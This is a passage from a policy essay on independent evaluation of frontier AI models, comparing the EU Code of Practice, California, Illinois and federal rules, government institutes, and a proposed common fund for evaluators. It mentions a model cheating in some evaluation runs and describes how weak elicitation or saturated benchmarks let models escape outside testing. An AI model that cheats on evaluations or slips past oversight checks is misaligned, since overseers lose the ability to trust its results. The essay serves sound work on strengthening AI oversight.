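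| California SB 813 | Law; state criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Nobody | Developer may choose and pay | State agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | Auditor must be financially independent of developers | No body named |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 | Six signatories | Developer | No legal check |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill; introduced July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Evaluator needs a federal licence | Department of Commerce |

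### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess them for "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Code of Practice offers one way to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary, and by September 2026 the page listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show compliance with the Act in another way. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, including by demanding access to models.

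With two exceptions, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to testing it themselves.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full assessment, and the developer must have no reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must pose no materially different danger, score no higher on up-to-date "light-weight benchmarks", and have no known feature that makes it riskier.

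*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. Once the company has shown that Opus is safe, it has very little left to do for the other two. This saves scarce testing time. But the developer runs the benchmarks that determine whether outsiders test the model, so weak elicitation or a saturated benchmark could let a much stronger model avoid outside testing. The Code calls for a safety margin that allows for measurement error, but doesn't specify its size.

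The other exception applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. The search must start early, and the Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is realistic because there are few evaluators, but a developer that offered a low fee or harsh secrecy terms might get no applicants and still qualify.

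Under the Code, developers must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing budget. "As appropriate", this includes access to the model's internal activity, its raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk. The developer first judges what is appropriate, but must tell the AI Office what access it gave. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AL1, the lowest of the three proposed access levels, sets the same minimum.

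The AI Office normally receives a report by the time a model goes on sale, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The report explains why the developer chose its evaluators and how their input affected the decision to release. It also includes the evaluators' own reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five samples would miss the cheating 59% of the time, but the AI Office can ask for more. The public gets at most a summary without commercial secrets. The evaluators' findings do not bind the developer, which sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

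The Code's terms are more generous for outsiders who test a model after its release. Unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, its raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months, so a critical report could appear just before the model's successor.

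### California and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law creates a class of state-approved evaluators called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers do not have to use one (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026).

The state's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to write the criteria. It must consider whether an applicant employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. IVOs may charge those companies market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The EU Code's wording is stricter because it rules out financial dependence on the developer, but it doesn't specify whether a single fee would count as dependence.

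SB 813 gives IVOs no right of access to a model. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding, but it doesn't have to publish its findings. The agency must write procedures for suspending IVOs, including for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

An earlier version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers more reason to hire an approved evaluator. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Dropping the presumption weakens the incentive to get an audit, but also the incentive to look for a lenient auditor. Connecticut's pilot programme,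 with up to five IVOs, keeps some of that incentive by letting companies that pass use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires California to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters. CIO Dive reports that the law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards audit requirements.

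Illinois already requires large frontier developers, under SB 315, to undergo an annual audit concerned with catastrophic risk. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but Kalkar and colleagues found that the law names no authority to designate auditors.

Financial independence will be hard to achieve if developers pay for their own audits. Few companies are large enough to need the audit, and a firm that does only this work and has five clients must get at least a fifth of its income from one of them. A big accounting or consulting firm would depend less on each fee but, like Accenture, might have other business with the developer.

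### Federal bills and the White House Accord

The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties support, would require IVOs to check twice a year that the largest developers are reducing catastrophic risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would develop standards for the evaluations. At the current pace, a developer would release about three models between assessments, so their timing could matter as much as the quality of the tests.

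A separate discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license the IVOs and would protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would prevent developers from silencing honest evaluators by threatening to sue, but it would also prevent people harmed by a careless evaluation from suing the evaluator.

Kalkar and colleagues also describe a draft bill that Anthropic has offered to Congress. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A capability evaluation can show that a model would help an attacker, but usually not that an attack is imminent. An evaluator could therefore find a serious danger without triggering government action.

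President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but it has no legal force. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump planned to name someone to oversee it. Kalkar and colleagues object that the Accord endorses a system in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators. The Accord may still make it embarrassing for a signatory to have no outside auditor, but a company that hires a lenient one faces no legal penalty.

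### Governments as evaluators

A government institute that takes no money from developers can report findings they dislike without losing a contract, but independence requires more than that. Adan and colleagues ask whether an evaluator can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish freely, keep testing from one release to the next, and run hostile tests without losing access. Where access is voluntary, as it is for the British and American institutes, a developer can still withhold its next model. An institute can test a public model without permission, but any warning then comes after release.

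The EU's AI Office is in a stronger legal position because it can demand a model, but that right is of little use without people who can design good tests. In the third joint exercise by government institutes, the AI Office ran tests that others had designed, which Adan and colleagues call "execution without design". Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any models. In all three exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models, so a joint report can carry many countries' names while mainly reflecting the methods of one or two.

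Institutes also depend on their governments. Kalkar and colleagues warn that political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps can affect public bodies that oversee evaluators, and the same pressures apply to institutes that do their own testing. Salary caps are a particular problem because AI companies compete for the same experts. In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. This doesn't show that any minister altered a result, but ministers can change what an institute tests, and checking its published scores wouldn't reveal a danger it had stopped testing for.

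### A common fund

Under a proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, developers would pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. The law would require each developer to pay a fee based on its expected number of models and how complex they are to assess. The fees would go into a common fund, and an administrator independent of both developers and evaluators would choose and pay the evaluators. American companies already pay a similar compulsory fee to support the board that oversees their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the government's review of their products.

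This works only if the fee is compulsory. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, gets its money from a trust that Meta cannot revoke. The trust began with $130 million for six years, but the board still relies on Meta to add more money to it.

Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. A committee would check their expertise and security before comparing prices. If several bidders qualified, it would rotate the work among them or choose competitively. A developer could object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

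This differs from the random assignment used in the Gujarat audit experiment. A committee can match specialists to the job, but developers can lobby it, and evaluators may try to please it. A random draw from an accredited pool avoids both problems but might assign a biologist to test a model's hacking skills. Separate pools for each type of risk would prevent such mismatches, provided each pool contained several evaluators without conflicts of interest.

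A separate arbitrator would settle disputes over access. An evaluator could also formally report that the evidence was insufficient, which would stop a developer from passing by withholding information.

The overseer would review a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and those that attracted credible complaints. An overseer that reviewed whole evaluations might miss a careless evaluator for a long time. If it repeated one evaluation in five, an evaluator who carried out four a year would have a 41% chance of having none repeated that year. Rechecking a random fifth of the tasks in every evaluation would be better at catching invented or careless scores. If 25 scores were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.4%.

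Kalkar and colleagues want to set aside a reserve for further tests that neither developers nor the original evaluator could veto, and the fund could use it to catch weak elicitation. They also suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, as some forensic laboratories do. This would resemble an auditing game in which the blue team doesn't know it is being tested.

### Staff, secrecy and unfinished methods

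Any of these schemes needs more evaluators. Suppose five developers each released a model every two months, and a law required a separate 20-day test of every model for each of three dangers. That would mean 90 tests a year, or 1,800 working days, which is full-time work for about eight specialist teams. Testing one model from each developer every six months would need only about three teams, but most models would go untested. Having a second team repeat each test would double the number of teams needed.

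Hiring from AI companies would fill some of the gap, but Kalkar and colleagues warn that today's evaluators overlap heavily with developers' staff and often think about risk the same way. If nearly all evaluators share the same assumptions, assigning them at random will not remove the bias.

More evaluators also means more people who could leak a model's secrets or have them stolen. The EU Code requires outside evaluators to have proper information security and to agree to protect confidential material. Kalkar and colleagues propose adding background checks and controlled environments that restrict copying. These measures reduce the risk but favour large firms that can afford them, which makes the shortage of evaluators worse.

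Delay may burden a developer more than fees do. Twenty business days is about half the usual gap between releases, so developers would have to give evaluators access before a model was finished or delay its release. Testing early saves time, but the model may change between testing and release.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative said the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry of auditors without such standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust. Supporters replied that registered auditors could give the public the kind of confidence financial audits provide. The Chamber's concern is reasonable, because official approval can make a weak method look reliable.

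Detailed standards could also preserve a bad method. Tests with a fixed token budget, for example, would soon understate what new models can do. The EU Code avoids this by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods without naming a budget, but people can disagree about what qualifies. Kalkar and colleagues would phase in requirements as researchers validate each method, and have evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists. This seems better than waiting until the science is settled, since rules on conflicts of interest and publication don't require knowing the best way to test a model.

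### Which rules have been tested

The rules with the best experimental support are mostly not yet in force.

| Safeguard | Where it appears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer assigns and pays the evaluator | Common-fund proposal | Part of the package that reduced false reports in Gujarat |
| Checks on a random sample of the work | Common-fund proposal | Part of the same package |
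| Government approval of evaluators | SB 813, FRONTIER AI Act | Gujarat's auditors already needed certificates, and many still reported falsely |
| Fees that do not depend on the result | SB 813, common-fund proposal | Forensic experts on a fixed fee still favoured the side they thought had hired them |
| Reports on changes in funding | SB 813 | Experiments on disclosure gave mixed results |
| Compulsory levy | Common-fund proposal | Analogy with accounting and drug regulation |
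| Limits on delaying publication, and bans on retaliation | EU Code | No direct experiment |

Approval and fixed fees may still be worth having, because they exclude incompetent evaluators and outright bribes. But under SB 813, the client also chooses and pays the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues point out that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could shop around among government-designated rating agencies until one gave their securities the top rating.

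The evidence for assigning evaluators independently comes from pollution audits, so applying it to AI also relies partly on analogy. Illinois could test the practice directly by requiring two audits per developer for a few years, one by a firm the developer chose and one by a firm drawn at random. Both firms would need the same access and definition of the risk. If the choice of auditor made no difference, the chance that the developer's chosen firm would report the lower risk for all of eight developers would be 1 in 256. The test would show whether the developer's choice affects the result, but not which auditor was right.
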